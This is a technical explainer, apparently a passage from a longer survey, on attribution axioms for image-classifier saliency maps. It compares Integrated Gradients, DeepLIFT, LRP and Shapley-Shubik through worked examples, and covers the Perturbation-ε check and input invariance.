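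The mask remains visible as the border between sharp and blurred areas. PICs don't retrain the network, so it can't learn to associate masks with classes. The mask's outline could still affect the prediction, particularly for XRAI, whose segments follow object edges. A tester could check this by applying the mask to an unrelated photograph and seeing whether the probability of the original class rises.

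The remedies above don't transfer easily to PICs. Noisy linear filling would distort the horizontal axis, because random noise compresses badly and would increase the file size without adding evidence. Zheng and colleagues plan to try Gaussian blur as a replacement, but their method removes at most 10% of an image. In a bokeh image that shows the most salient 5%, the other 95% is blurred. Fine-tuning a network for such images would require much heavier masking, and their fine-tuned networks agreed least with the original when masking was heavy.

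## Sensitivity, implementation invariance and the other attribution axioms

Axioms are rules for testing attribution methods without altering any photographs. A proof can show that a method obeys an axiom, or a single counterexample can show that it doesn't. Sundararajan and colleagues borrowed several of their axioms from economists who study how to share the cost of a project. There, the inputs are the participants' demands, the output is the total cost, and the attributions are the participants' bills.

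### Six axioms and the reasons for them

In the table, F is the network's output, x is the image and x′ is the baseline. A feature is a single input number, such as the red value of one pixel.

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity(a) | If x and x′ differ in only one feature and F(x) ≠ F(x′), that feature gets a non-zero attribution |
| Sensitivity(b) | If F does not depend on a feature, that feature gets zero |
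| Implementation invariance | Two networks with the same output on every input get the same attributions |
| Completeness | The attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′) |
| Linearity | The attributions for aF + bG are a times those for F plus b times those for G |
| Symmetry preservation | If swapping two features never changes F, and the two have equal values in x and equal values in x′, they get equal attributions |

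Sensitivity(a) covers the easiest case of assigning credit, where only one feature changed and so must explain the change in output. Sensitivity(b), which economists call the dummy axiom, covers features that have no effect on the output. If the corner of a photograph never affects the network's output, the map should give the corner zero attribution.

Implementation invariance matters because a network often has more weights than it needs to represent its function, so training from different random starting points can produce different weights with identical outputs. Sundararajan and colleagues think it undesirable for the map to change in such cases. They point out that the ordinary meaning of crediting an output to its inputs doesn't involve how the output was computed.

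Completeness makes the size of an attribution meaningful, which matters when people use the network's score as a number, as in setting an insurance premium. Sundararajan and colleagues applied IG to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target such as a protein. For one molecule, pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of the score and all other pairs −3%. These percentages would be hard to interpret if the attributions had no fixed total.

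Linearity means that if you average the scores of two classifiers, the map for the combination is the average of their maps. Symmetry preservation means that features that play the same role get equal credit. For example, if a network's output depends only on x₁ + x₂, and both features go from 0 to 1, neither should get more credit than the other.

### A zero gradient where the output has changed

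Sundararajan and colleagues show that gradients violate sensitivity(a) with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 at the baseline x = 0 to 1 at the input x = 2, because the ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0. Since x is the only feature, it should get a non-zero attribution. But f is flat above x = 1, so the gradient at 2 is zero, and so is gradient times input.

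IG recovers the whole rise in output, as it did for the saturated network with two inputs. The slope averages 0.5 between 0 and 2, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1. LIME may miss the rise. The function is constant between 1.5 and 2.5, so a local model fitted only to inputs in that range would give x an attribution of zero. This is why Sundararajan and colleagues note that LIME cannot guarantee sensitivity.

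### Completeness and what follows from it

The proof that IG is complete takes a few lines. Let φ(α) be the network's output at the blend x′ + α(x − x′). By the chain rule, its slope is

φ′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ

with the derivatives taken at that blend. Integrating the left side from α = 0 to α = 1 gives φ(1) − φ(0), which is F(x) − F(x′). Integrating the right side gives the sum of the IG attributions.

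For the last step, Sundararajan and colleagues assume only that F is continuous and has slopes almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that this is not enough, because the function called Cantor's staircase rises from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere. They prove completeness for functions whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in input, if slopes exist at almost every point on the line from baseline to image.

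Common networks meet the condition on the size of changes but can fail the condition on slopes. For max(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), x₁ = x₂ along the entire line from baseline to input. Neither slope exists there, so IG is undefined. Software still returns an answer because it assigns some slope at those points.

Sensitivity(a) follows from completeness for IG. Suppose x and x′ differ only in feature i. Every other feature j has xⱼ − x′ⱼ = 0, so its attribution is zero. By completeness, feature i's attribution then equals F(x) − F(x′), which is nonzero if the outputs differ.

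Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) show in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that completeness implies sensitivity only if unchanged features get zero attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues state the implication for attribution methods in general, without this condition. A method that always attributes the total change in the model's output to the top-left pixel is complete, but if only the bottom-right pixel changes, that pixel gets zero attribution.

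### Two networks that compute the same function

To show that some methods break implementation invariance, Sundararajan and colleagues use these two networks:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The networks f and g compute the same function, and differ only in that f subtracts 1 after the inner ReLU and g subtracts it before. If x₁ is at least 1, then ReLU(x₁) − 1 equals ReLU(x₁ − 1), so f and g are equal. If x₁ is less than 1, the outer ReLU receives a negative number in f and a number no greater than zero in g, so both networks output 0.

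Both networks output 0 at the baseline (0, 0) and 1 at the input (3, 1). Points on the straight line between them have the form (3α, α), and the output there is 0 until α = ½ and 2α − 1 afterwards. The slopes for x₁ and x₂ are both 0 on the first half of the line, then 1 and −1 on the second half. IG therefore attributes 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 to x₁ and 1 × (−0.5) = −0.5 to x₂. The calculation uses only the function's values and slopes, so the result is the same for f and g.

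For each ReLU, DeepLIFT's rescale rule divides the change in the unit's output by the change in its input to get a multiplier. It then multiplies the multipliers along the route from each feature to the output.

| Step | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| Outer ReLU, input | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Outer ReLU, output | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Outer multiplier | 1/2 | 1 |
| Inner ReLU for x₁, input | 0 to 3 | −1 to 2 |
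| Inner ReLU for x₁, output | 0 to 3 | 0 to 2 |
| Inner multiplier for x₁ | 1 | 2/3 |
| Attribution of x₁ | 3 × 1 × 1/2 = 1.5 | 3 × 2/3 × 1 = 2 |
| Attribution of x₂ | 1 × 1 × (−1) × 1/2 = −0.5 | 1 × 1 × (−1) × 1 = −1 |

Both pairs add up to 1, so we can't use completeness to decide which is right. Sundararajan and colleagues say the pairs differ because the chain rule holds for gradients but not for ratios of finite changes. But such ratios do multiply correctly along a single chain of units, because the intermediate changes cancel. The discrepancy in this example comes from the outer ReLU, which combines two signals. How much of each it passes back depends on its input at the baseline, which is −1 in f and 0 in g.

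Sundararajan and colleagues report that LRP also gives f and g different attributions, but this depends on how LRP treats the constant −1. If the constant receives no share of the relevance, LRP gives the same two attributions as DeepLIFT. If it receives its own share, LRP gives (3, −1) for both networks, the same result as gradient times input.

Guided backpropagation has a different problem with f. The signal starts at the output as 1, passes through the outer ReLU, and is multiplied by −1 on its way to ReLU(x₂). Guided backpropagation blocks negative signals, so x₂ gets zero attribution for every input. But if x₁ stays at 3 and x₂ goes from 0 to 1, the output falls from 2 to 1, so the zero attribution violates sensitivity(a).

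The same blocking breaks implementation invariance. A network can output x directly or compute it as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). At x = −1, guided backpropagation gives a slope of 1 for the direct version and 0 for the ReLU version.

### Which methods satisfy which axioms

The table applies the definitions above literally, to the function a network computes rather than to how the network implements it. "Gradient" means signed slopes. Occlusion here means resetting one feature at a time to its baseline value. The z⁺ rule is a version of LRP that passes relevance only to inputs that increase a unit's value. The Shapley-Shubik method averages over the orders in which features can change from baseline to input, as a later example shows.

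| Method | Sensitivity(a) | Sensitivity(b) | Implementation invariance | Completeness | Linearity | Symmetry preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gradient times input | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Guided backpropagation | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| LRP, z⁺ rule | No | No | No | Only if F(x′) = 0 | No | No |
| DeepLIFT, rescale rule | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
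| Occlusion | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| IG | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Guided IG | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Shapley-Shubik | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

DeepLIFT's failure on sensitivity(b) follows from its failure on implementation invariance. A network that computes f − g always outputs zero, so it depends on neither feature. But DeepLIFT is linear, so it gives this network the attributions for f minus those for g, which are −0.5 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂. More generally, if a linear method satisfies sensitivity(b), its attributions for f − g must be zero whenever f and g are equivalent. It must then give both networks the same attributions, so it also satisfies implementation invariance.

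Guided IG fails linearity because its path depends on the network. For F = x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the two slopes are equal throughout, so both features move together and each gets ½. For F = x₁, the attributions are 1 and 0. Linearity would therefore require 1.5 and 0.5 for the sum x₁x₂ + x₁, but Guided IG without anchor points gives 2 and 0. The slope for x₂ is smaller at the start, so the method moves x₂ all the way first, which doesn't change the output. Moving x₁ then produces the whole increase of 2.

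Some published tables disagree with these entries. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, compare 27 methods on nine axioms. They credit DeepLIFT with sensitivity(b) and symmetry preservation, which is reasonable if a feature "does not matter" only when nothing in the network connects it to the output, but not if the axioms refer to the function the network computes. On implementation invariance, one of their tables gives DeepLIFT a "yes" for the rescale rule, and another gives it a conditional pass. The "yes" can't be right, because the attributions for f and g use the rescale rule and both networks contain only ReLUs and linear steps.

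Sarpong and Commey also list Guided IG as failing symmetry preservation, but Kapishnikov and colleagues prove that it preserves symmetry. Whenever two interchangeable features have equal values, their slopes are equal too, so the method moves both or neither.

Grad-CAM doesn't fit this table well because it scores regions of an internal layer. Sarpong and Commey classify it as incomplete at the pixel level and as implementation invariant only for some architectures.

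### The claim that IG is unique

IG follows a straight line from the baseline to the image, but other paths are possible. A path method scores each feature by adding up the output's slope with respect to that feature times the feature's change along a chosen path. For F = x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the straight line gives each feature ½. The curve x₂ = x₁² gives x₁ the area under the curve, ⅓, and x₂ the area above it, ⅔.

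Sundararajan and colleagues argue for IG in two steps. Citing a theorem from the cost-sharing literature, they state that path methods are the only methods that satisfy implementation invariance, sensitivity(b), linearity and completeness. They then prove that IG is the only path method that preserves symmetry. Later work found gaps in both steps.

Lundstrom and colleagues show that the cost-sharing theorem doesn't apply to neural networks, because it assumes that costs never fall when demand rises and that nobody's share is negative. A class score can fall when a pixel gets brighter, so attributions must be allowed to be negative. Allowing negative attributions also allows methods whose paths double back, which the theorem excludes.

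Such a method can produce strange attributions. For F = x₁x₂, suppose the path goes once around the unit square, from (0, 0) through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) back to (0, 0), and then through (1, 0) to (1, 1). The attribution to x₂ increases by 1 each time x₂ rises while x₁ is 1, which happens twice, and the attribution to x₁ decreases by 1 when x₁ falls while x₂ is 1. The result is 2 for x₂ and −1 for x₁, even though raising x₁ never lowers the output within the square. The attributions add up to 1, as completeness requires, and the method also satisfies the other three axioms.

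To exclude these cases, Lundstrom and colleagues add an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. It requires that no attribution be negative if the output never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their values in the image. They prove that any method satisfying this axiom, completeness, linearity and sensitivity(b) is a path method whose features never reverse direction, or a weighted average of such methods. They define an attribution method as depending only on the function, which guarantees implementation invariance. The proof covers smooth functions, and they extend it to ReLU networks under some conditions on the paths.

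In practice, BlurIG may follow a path that doubles back, because a pixel can get brighter and then darker again as a blurred photograph sharpens.

To see why the symmetry theorem holds, suppose two features both go from 0 to 1, but x₁ is greater than x₂ on some stretch. We can construct a function that is symmetric in the two features and changes only on that stretch, where it behaves like a product. As with the curve above, x₂ gets more of the credit, so the method doesn't preserve symmetry. The only way to avoid this for every function is to move the two features together.

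However, the symmetry axiom applies only when the two features have equal values in both the image and the baseline. Lerma and Lucas construct a path method that follows a straight line in those cases and a bent path in others. For F = x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0.5), IG gives each feature 0.25, while their method gives about 0.229 and 0.271. Their method still satisfies the axiom, so IG is not the only path method that preserves symmetry. They dispute the uniqueness theorem, but they call their construction artificial and see no reason to use it in place of IG. Guided IG is a less artificial method that also bends its path and preserves symmetry, though its path also depends on the network.

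### Later characterisations

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) repairs the uniqueness claim in several ways. One is to add affine scale invariance, which requires attributions to stay the same when we change a feature's units and adjust the network to match. For example, attributions should not depend on whether the network receives a temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius.

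With this axiom, IG is the only symmetry-preserving method among those that follow a single path without reversals. If we rescale every feature that changes so that it goes from 0 to 1, these features share the same start and end values, so symmetry preservation forces them to move together along a diagonal. Undoing the rescaling turns this diagonal into the straight line from the baseline to the image, which is IG's path. The curved path of Lerma and Lucas violates the axiom because its shape depends on the units.

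This axiom allows a different change of units for each feature. That makes sense for a model whose inputs are temperatures and weights, but it is less obviously necessary for pixels, which all use the same scale.

The other characterisations don't assume a path method at the outset. Two of them keep completeness and linearity:

- Proportionality requires that if the output depends only on the sum of the features, and the baseline is zero, each attribution is proportional to the feature's value. Together with completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity and affine scale invariance, it leaves only IG.
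- Symmetric monotonicity compares credit per unit of change. If the slope of one function in feature i is never greater than the slope of another function in feature j, feature i's credit per unit must not be greater either. For smooth functions, this axiom, completeness, linearity and sensitivity(b) leave only IG.

The last characterisation of IG starts from products of powers of the inputs, such as F = x₁¹⁰⁰x₂. With baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 2), the output rises from 0 to 2¹⁰¹. IG divides this rise in proportion to the exponents, giving 100/101 to x₁ and 1/101 to x₂. IG is the only method that divides all such products this way and whose attributions for better and better polynomial approximations of a smooth function approach its attributions for the function itself.

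How much these results favour IG depends on how compelling the additional axioms are. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn say that proportionality seems more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining a model, and they doubt that any single attribution method is best. They suggest using the less common axioms as a guide to where IG is suitable. All the results take the baseline as given. For F = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), Sarpong and Commey note that IG gives (½, ½) with baseline (0, 0) but (0, 1) with baseline (1, 0), because only x₂ differs between the second baseline and the input.

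### How IG and Shapley-Shubik divide credit differently

Sundararajan and colleagues point out that averaging over several paths produces other methods that satisfy all six axioms. The best known is the Shapley-Shubik method. It switches features one at a time from their baseline values to their actual values, credits each with the resulting change in output, and averages these credits over every possible order.

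For F = min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), the output rises from 0 to 1. IG follows the straight line of points (α, 3α), so x₁ is always the smaller number. Along this line, F has slope 1 with respect to x₁ and 0 with respect to x₂, so IG gives all the credit to x₁.

Shapley-Shubik averages each feature's credit over the two orders in which x₁ and x₂ can switch. In both orders, the output stays at 0 after the first switch, since min(1, 0) = min(0, 3) = 0, and rises to 1 after the second. The feature that switches second therefore gets full credit and the other gets none. Each feature is second in one of the two orders, so each receives ½ on average.

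Both answers are defensible. IG credits the feature that limits the output along the whole path from the baseline to the input, while Shapley-Shubik credits both features because neither changes the output on its own. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result somewhat subjective.

The example also shows a weakness of IG. At (1, 1.01) IG gives all the credit to x₁, but at (1.01, 1) it gives all the credit to x₂, although the two inputs are almost the same and the output is 1 for both. Shapley-Shubik divides the credit evenly at both points. Lundstrom and colleagues prove more generally that IG can be hypersensitive to small changes in the input when a network contains ReLUs or maximum operations. For networks with sufficiently smooth gradients, they bound how fast the attributions can change.

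In practice, IG takes less computation than Shapley-Shubik. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features even in greyscale, which gives 10,000 factorial possible orders. Shapley-Shubik can be estimated from a few sampled orders, but each one takes 10,000 runs of the network, while IG usually needs 20 to 300 gradient computations in total. Shapley-Shubik also runs the network on images that combine pixels from the original and the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues speculate that some of these images are so unlike the training data that they distort the attributions, much as blacked-out pixels can distort a deletion curve.

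### Whether implementation invariance should be compulsory

Defenders of LRP and similar methods accept that they break implementation invariance, but not all of them regard this as a defect. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) describes the methods as explaining a prediction from a message-passing point of view, which depends on the network's structure by design. The networks f and g differ in structure, because in g the signal from x₁ has to pass a threshold of 1 before it meets the signal from x₂, while in f the outer unit applies the threshold to both signals together. If an explanation is meant to describe how a network reaches its output, it may be right for the explanations of f and g to differ.

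This disagreement comes from different definitions of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg's definition refers to the model's reasoning process, which can differ between two networks that give the same output for every input. Implementation invariance makes sense if a map should match the network's behaviour, as in the definition used by Shanklin and colleagues.

Some applications need attributions that depend on the network's structure. *Pruning by Explaining* (2019), for example, uses LRP to decide which parts of a network to delete. Even so, the paper lists the lack of implementation invariance as an open problem and suggests that the best results may require first rewriting the network in a standard form.

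A saliency map scores pixels, and people read a bright pixel as one that affected the output. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) warns that without implementation invariance, attributions may reflect unimportant features of a model's structure rather than the function it has learned. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) tests methods on grids of images, with a network in which each classification output receives signals from only one cell of the grid, so the other cells cannot affect it. Adding a specially constructed layer to VGG-19 left the function unchanged, but LRP with the z⁺ rule then moved nearly all of its attribution to the disconnected cells.

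A tiny network shows how an equivalent rewrite can have this effect. Let the output be x₁, and add two units that each compute ReLU(x₂), with weights of 100 and −100. They cancel, so the output still doesn't depend on x₂. At (1, 1), the z⁺ rule ignores the negative contribution and divides the relevance in proportion to the positive ones, which are 1 from x₁ and 100 from x₂, so x₂ gets about 99% of the relevance even though it cannot change the output.

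One could defend the rule as reporting the large signals from x₂ that really do pass through this network. A bright pixel would then no longer mean that the pixel affected the output, and viewers would need to know this to read the map correctly. A better defence is that these networks were designed to break the rule. They show that it can fail completely, but not that it often does on networks trained for ordinary use.

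However, some implementation differences arise in ordinary use. Many image networks follow a convolution with batch normalisation, a step that rescales the signals. Both are linear once training is over, so an engineer can merge them without changing any output, but LRP may then produce a different map. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* proposes canonization, which means always rewriting the network in a standard form before computing the map. This removes the differences that the standard form covers. Merging only neighbouring linear steps would not help with f and g, because a ReLU separates the two places where the networks subtract 1.

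Transformers multiply signals together, and one version of LRP for transformers splits the relevance of a product equally between its two factors. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) shows that the result depends on the order of multiplication. In its example, a network multiplies three numbers to get an output of 24. Equal splitting gives 12 to c and 6 each to a and b if the network computes (a × b) × c, but 12 to a and 6 each to b and c if it computes a × (b × c). The paper suggests that standard attention, the operation by which transformers combine information from different parts of the input, may have the same problem.

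The placement of brackets is no reason to say that c matters twice as much as a, so implementation invariance is hard to give up for a map of pixels. Researchers who want to explain the internal computation can reasonably drop the axiom, but they should say which form of the network and which propagation rule they used, since both affect the map.

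## The Perturbation-ε check and what the axioms do not guarantee

IG satisfies all six axioms, yet it can give a pixel zero attribution even when removing that pixel would destroy the prediction. Neither Sensitivity(a) nor Completeness rules this out. Sensitivity(a) applies only when the image and the baseline differ in a single feature, and a photograph differs from a black baseline in almost every pixel. Completeness constrains only the sum of the attributions. Some researchers have therefore proposed comparing attributions with the effect of removing particular features.

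### Sensitivity-n

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, extend completeness to smaller sets of features. Let Aᵢ be the attribution of feature i. A method satisfies sensitivity-n if, for every set S of n features,

Σ Aᵢ over i in S = F(x) − F(x with the features in S set to zero)

When n is the total number of features, this is completeness with a baseline of zeros. When n is 1, each attribution must equal the drop in output when only that feature is removed, which is what occlusion measures.

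No method can satisfy the equation for every n on every network. For F = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), removing either feature lowers the output by 1, and so does removing both. Sensitivity-1 therefore requires each attribution to be 1, while sensitivity-2 requires them to add up to 1. These requirements conflict because a single number per feature cannot represent how that feature's effect depends on the others. Ancona and colleagues prove that gradient times input, IG, DeepLIFT, occlusion and one version of LRP satisfy sensitivity-n for all n only if the model behaves linearly.

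They therefore measured how close each method comes. For each input and each n, they drew 100 random sets of n features and computed the correlation between the summed attributions and the actual drop in output. They averaged the results over 1,000 inputs and varied n from one to about 80% of the features. Occlusion was best at identifying the few most important features, but its correlation fell steadily as the sets grew. They recommend methods such as IG and DeepLIFT for capturing the joint effects of many features.

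On an image of a handwritten zero, for example, IG gave high attributions to the empty space in the middle of the digit, and occlusion did not. Removing pixels in the order occlusion ranked them changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, IG's order had the larger effect. Ancona and colleagues suggest that the pixels in the middle matter little individually but a lot together.

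Correlation is a weaker test than the equation. Doubling every attribution would leave the correlation unchanged, but the sums would no longer match the drops.

### The Perturbation-ε requirement

In the XRAI paper, Kapishnikov and colleagues relax sensitivity-1 into a requirement called Perturbation-ε. Let Δy be the drop in output when feature i is set to zero and all other features stay fixed. For a chosen ε between 0 and 1, the attribution must satisfy

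Aᵢ ≥ ε × Δy

With ε = 0.1, for example, a pixel whose removal lowers the class probability by 0.5 must receive an attribution of at least 0.05. A method that satisfies sensitivity-1 meets the requirement with equality at ε = 1. Kapishnikov and colleagues present the requirement as a sanity check, so failing it counts against a method, but passing it does not prove the method is good.

Completeness limits how large ε can be. Suppose a network outputs 1 if all N features are present and 0 if any is missing. Removing any one feature lowers the output by 1, but complete attributions add up to 1, so at least one feature gets 1/N or less. For a photograph with 150,528 input numbers, a complete method can pass only if ε is below about 0.000007. With a larger ε, every complete method would fail on this network, so the useful version of the check is the weakest one, which looks for attributions of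 zero where removing a feature clearly changes the output.

### Two pixels and a peak

Kapishnikov and colleagues test methods on invented functions instead of trained networks. Their images have only two pixels, x₁ and x₂, with values from 0 to 255. The simulation works as follows:

1. Lay a grid of 20 by 20 points over all possible images.
2. Give each grid point a random score between 0 and 0.5.
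3. Set the score at (127, 127) to 1.0.
4. Join the points into a smooth surface with bicubic interpolation.
5. Compute the attributions of both pixels at (127, 127).
6. Repeat with new random scores.

A method fails if either pixel gets zero or near-zero attribution in some runs. Both pixels matter at the peak, because moving to any other grid point would lower the score to at most 0.5 and change the prediction.

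The gradient fails because a smooth surface is level at the top of a peak, so both slopes are zero. Multiplying by the pixel values leaves both attributions at zero, so gradient times input fails too. In a real network, the gradient near a peak may be nonzero, but Kapishnikov and colleagues note that its direction can be arbitrary.

IG can fail because its attributions depend on the surface between the baseline and the peak. Its path runs diagonally from (0, 0) to (127, 127), across about half the grid. Along the way, the surface may slope down in the x₁ direction and up in the x₂ direction, which lowers the attribution to x₁ and raises the attribution to x₂. For example, if the final climb contributes 0.4 to each pixel, but the earlier part of the path contributes −0.4 to x₁ and 0.4 to x₂, the totals are 0 and 0.8. Kapishnikov and colleagues found surfaces on which IG attributed zero to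 one of the pixels.

They argue that a good method should be immune to this, because the surface far from the peak doesn't affect how the network treats images near the peak. In practice, they say, different initial weights or learning rates could produce different surfaces around the same peak. Results in *Signal or noise*, an evaluation of attribution methods for electrocardiograms, fit this concern. Maps from networks trained with different random seeds had an average correlation of only 0.52, although all the networks performed well. But equally accurate networks can rely on different parts of the recording, in which case faithful maps should differ. Implementation invariance doesn't determine whether the maps should agree, since it covers only networks with identical outputs on every input.

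The demand for locality also conflicts with how Sundararajan and colleagues handle saturation, since they use slopes far from the image. Perturbation-ε isn't local either, because setting x₁ to zero moves the image from (127, 127) to (0, 127), where the score is another random number. Two pixels that are equally important near the peak can therefore have different values of Δy, from about 0.5 to 1.

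The simulation proves that IG can fail, but Kapishnikov and colleagues don't report how often it did. Random surfaces may also be much rougher than the function a trained network computes.

### A failure that can be checked by hand

A smooth function with no randomness produces the same failure:

F(x₁, x₂) = x₂ − (x₁ − x₂)²

The output rises with x₂, but the network subtracts a penalty when the two pixels differ. The output is 1 for the image (1, 1) and 0 for the baseline (0, 0).

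The slopes are

∂F/∂x₁ = −2(x₁ − x₂)

∂F/∂x₂ = 1 + 2(x₁ − x₂)

On the straight line from baseline to image, x₁ always equals x₂. Along this line, the slope with respect to x₁ is 0 and the slope with respect to x₂ is 1, so IG gives x₁ an attribution of 0 and x₂ an attribution of 1.

Setting x₁ to zero and leaving x₂ at 1 gives F(0, 1) = 1 − 1 = 0, so removing x₁ reduces the score from 1 to 0. Perturbation-ε therefore requires x₁ to receive an attribution of at least ε × 1, and IG's attribution of zero fails for every positive ε. IG still satisfies completeness, because its attributions add up to 1. Sensitivity(a) does not apply, because the image and the baseline differ in two features.

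If the baseline were (0, 1), it would differ from the input only in x₁, so sensitivity(a) would apply and IG would give x₁ the full credit of 1. The attribution to x₁ therefore depends on the baseline value chosen for x₂.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG, baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley-Shubik, baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 2 | 3 |

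The Shapley-Shubik result shows that the failure is not specific to the straight path. The output falls from 0 to −1 if x₁ switches first and rises from 0 to 1 if it switches second. These effects cancel in the average, so x₁ gets zero attribution even though it is essential once x₂ is present. Occlusion passes the check at ε = 1 because it measures the same change that the check uses, but its attributions add up to three times the actual rise in output.

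### Why sums over regions are more reliable

XRAI sums IG's attributions over regions, and these sums can be more reliable than the attributions of single pixels. In the quadratic example, the two pixels' attributions sum to 1, which is the drop in output when both pixels disappear. IG splits this total badly between the two pixels, but the errors cancel in the sum.

The same holds for part of an image under one condition. Suppose the output has the form

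F(x) = G(pixels inside region R) + H(pixels outside R)

Linearity lets us compute the attributions for G and H separately and add them. By sensitivity(b), H contributes nothing to the attributions of pixels in R, and G contributes nothing to those of pixels outside. By completeness, the attributions inside R then add up to the change in G between baseline and image. F changes by the same amount when we replace the whole region with its baseline values, so the sum over the region is exactly right, even if IG divides it poorly among the pixels.

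The guarantee doesn't hold if pixels in different regions interact. If x₁ is in one region and x₂ in another, the region containing x₁ again gets zero. A segment is therefore reliable to the extent that it contains the pixels that interact, which XRAI's segmentation doesn't ensure.

Kapishnikov and colleagues sometimes infer more from completeness than it implies. In their example of a cat and a dog, adding the cat to an empty image raises the cat probability from near 0 to 1.0, and adding the dog then lowers it to 0.6. They conclude that the dog's region must receive −0.4. But if the dog is added first, the probability can stay near 0 until the cat raises it to 0.6, and the dog's region would then receive almost nothing. Completeness fixes only the total, which is 0.6 in both cases. IG fades in both animals at once, so how it divides the total depends on the outputs along that path.

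They also state that the two attributions in the simulation always add up to 1.0. With a black baseline, completeness makes the sum 1 − F(0, 0), which can be anywhere between 0.5 and 1 because the score at (0, 0) is random. Their argument for regions still holds, because even 0.5 is far from zero.

### Weaknesses of the check

The original definition leaves the sign of Δy unclear because it refers only to the amount of change in the output. If Δy is the new output minus the old one, an essential pixel has a negative Δy and passes the check even with an attribution of zero, which defeats the purpose. Reading Δy as the drop in output fixes this for pixels that support the class.

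The check can still give the wrong result for pixels that count against the class. Suppose removing one raises the probability by 0.4, so Δy = −0.4. With ε = 0.1, the attribution must be at least −0.04. An attribution of −0.4 fails even though it matches the effect exactly, while an attribution of zero passes. A better rule would require the attribution to have the same sign as Δy and a magnitude of at least ε|Δy|. Many methods might fail that rule, since Ancona and colleagues found that gradient-based methods were poor at predicting the sign on Inception V3, a large image network.

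Setting a pixel to zero changes nothing if it is already zero, so the check misses the black beetle's pixels, as IG does with a black baseline. If the software has rescaled pixel values to run from −1 to 1, zero is mid-grey, and the check tests the effect of turning pixels grey rather than black.

The most serious weakness is that removing one pixel at a time misses redundant evidence. An OR of two pixels can be written as

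F(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂

At (1, 1), the output is 1. Removing either pixel alone leaves it at 1, so Δy is zero for each, but removing both lowers it to 0. IG gives each pixel ½, but a map of zeros also passes Perturbation-ε. The gradient gives this map at (1, 1), where both slopes are zero. The map fails completeness because its values do not add up to the total rise of 1.

Photographs contain a lot of this redundancy. If one pixel of a dog's ear turns black, its neighbours still show the ear, and the output will often drop only slightly. Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a photograph with grey squares of different sizes, and the resulting maps focused on the main subject only when the squares were large. A version of Perturbation-ε for patches would catch more failures, but the tester would have to choose the patches, and removing each one would leave a larger unnatural gap in the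 image.

### Shifting the input without changing the prediction

A separate requirement, input invariance, also stems from the ambiguity of zero. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) requires a saliency map to stay the same when a change to the input affects neither the network's predictions nor how it responds to changes.

To construct such a change, they add a fixed pattern m to every image and cancel it inside the network. A unit in the first layer computes wᵀx + b, where w holds its weights and b is a constant called the bias. They replace the bias with

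b₂ = b − wᵀm

The unit's signal for the shifted image is then wᵀ(x + m) + b − wᵀm = wᵀx + b, the same as before. Everything after the first layer is also unchanged, and so are the slopes.

A one-weight example shows the problem. Suppose F₁(x) = 2x, where x is 1 for the white stroke of a digit and 0 for the black background. Subtracting 1 from every input and adding a bias to compensate gives F₂(x) = 2x + 2, where x is 0 for the stroke and −1 for the background. Gradient times input assigns 2 to the stroke and 0 to the background under F₁, but 0 and −2 under F₂. The attribution has moved from the digit to the background, although the outputs are the same.

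Kindermans and colleagues tested this shift on a handwritten-digit classifier that was 98.3% accurate in both encodings. In another test, they added a checkerboard pattern instead of a uniform shift.

| Method | Uniform shift | Checkerboard |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Same map | Same map |
| Guided backpropagation | Same map | Same map |
| Gradient times input | Changed | Changed |
| LRP | Changed | Changed |
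| IG, all-zero baseline | Changed | Changed |
| IG, baseline of the lowest pixel value | Same map | Changed |
| PatternAttribution | Same map | Same map |

PatternAttribution, a method from some of the same researchers, computes its reference point from how the training data vary, so any constant shift cancels out. SmoothGrad passes or fails along with the method it averages.

Kindermans and colleagues then chose a shift that would make a drawing of a cat appear in the map of a digit. For gradient times input, they solved for the pattern that makes slope times pixel value equal the drawing, and clipped it so the digit stayed visible. The cat appeared in the maps from gradient times input, LRP and both versions of IG. A person would notice a cat in the map of a digit, but the researchers warn that the same manipulation would be hard to spot in a model of sound or text.

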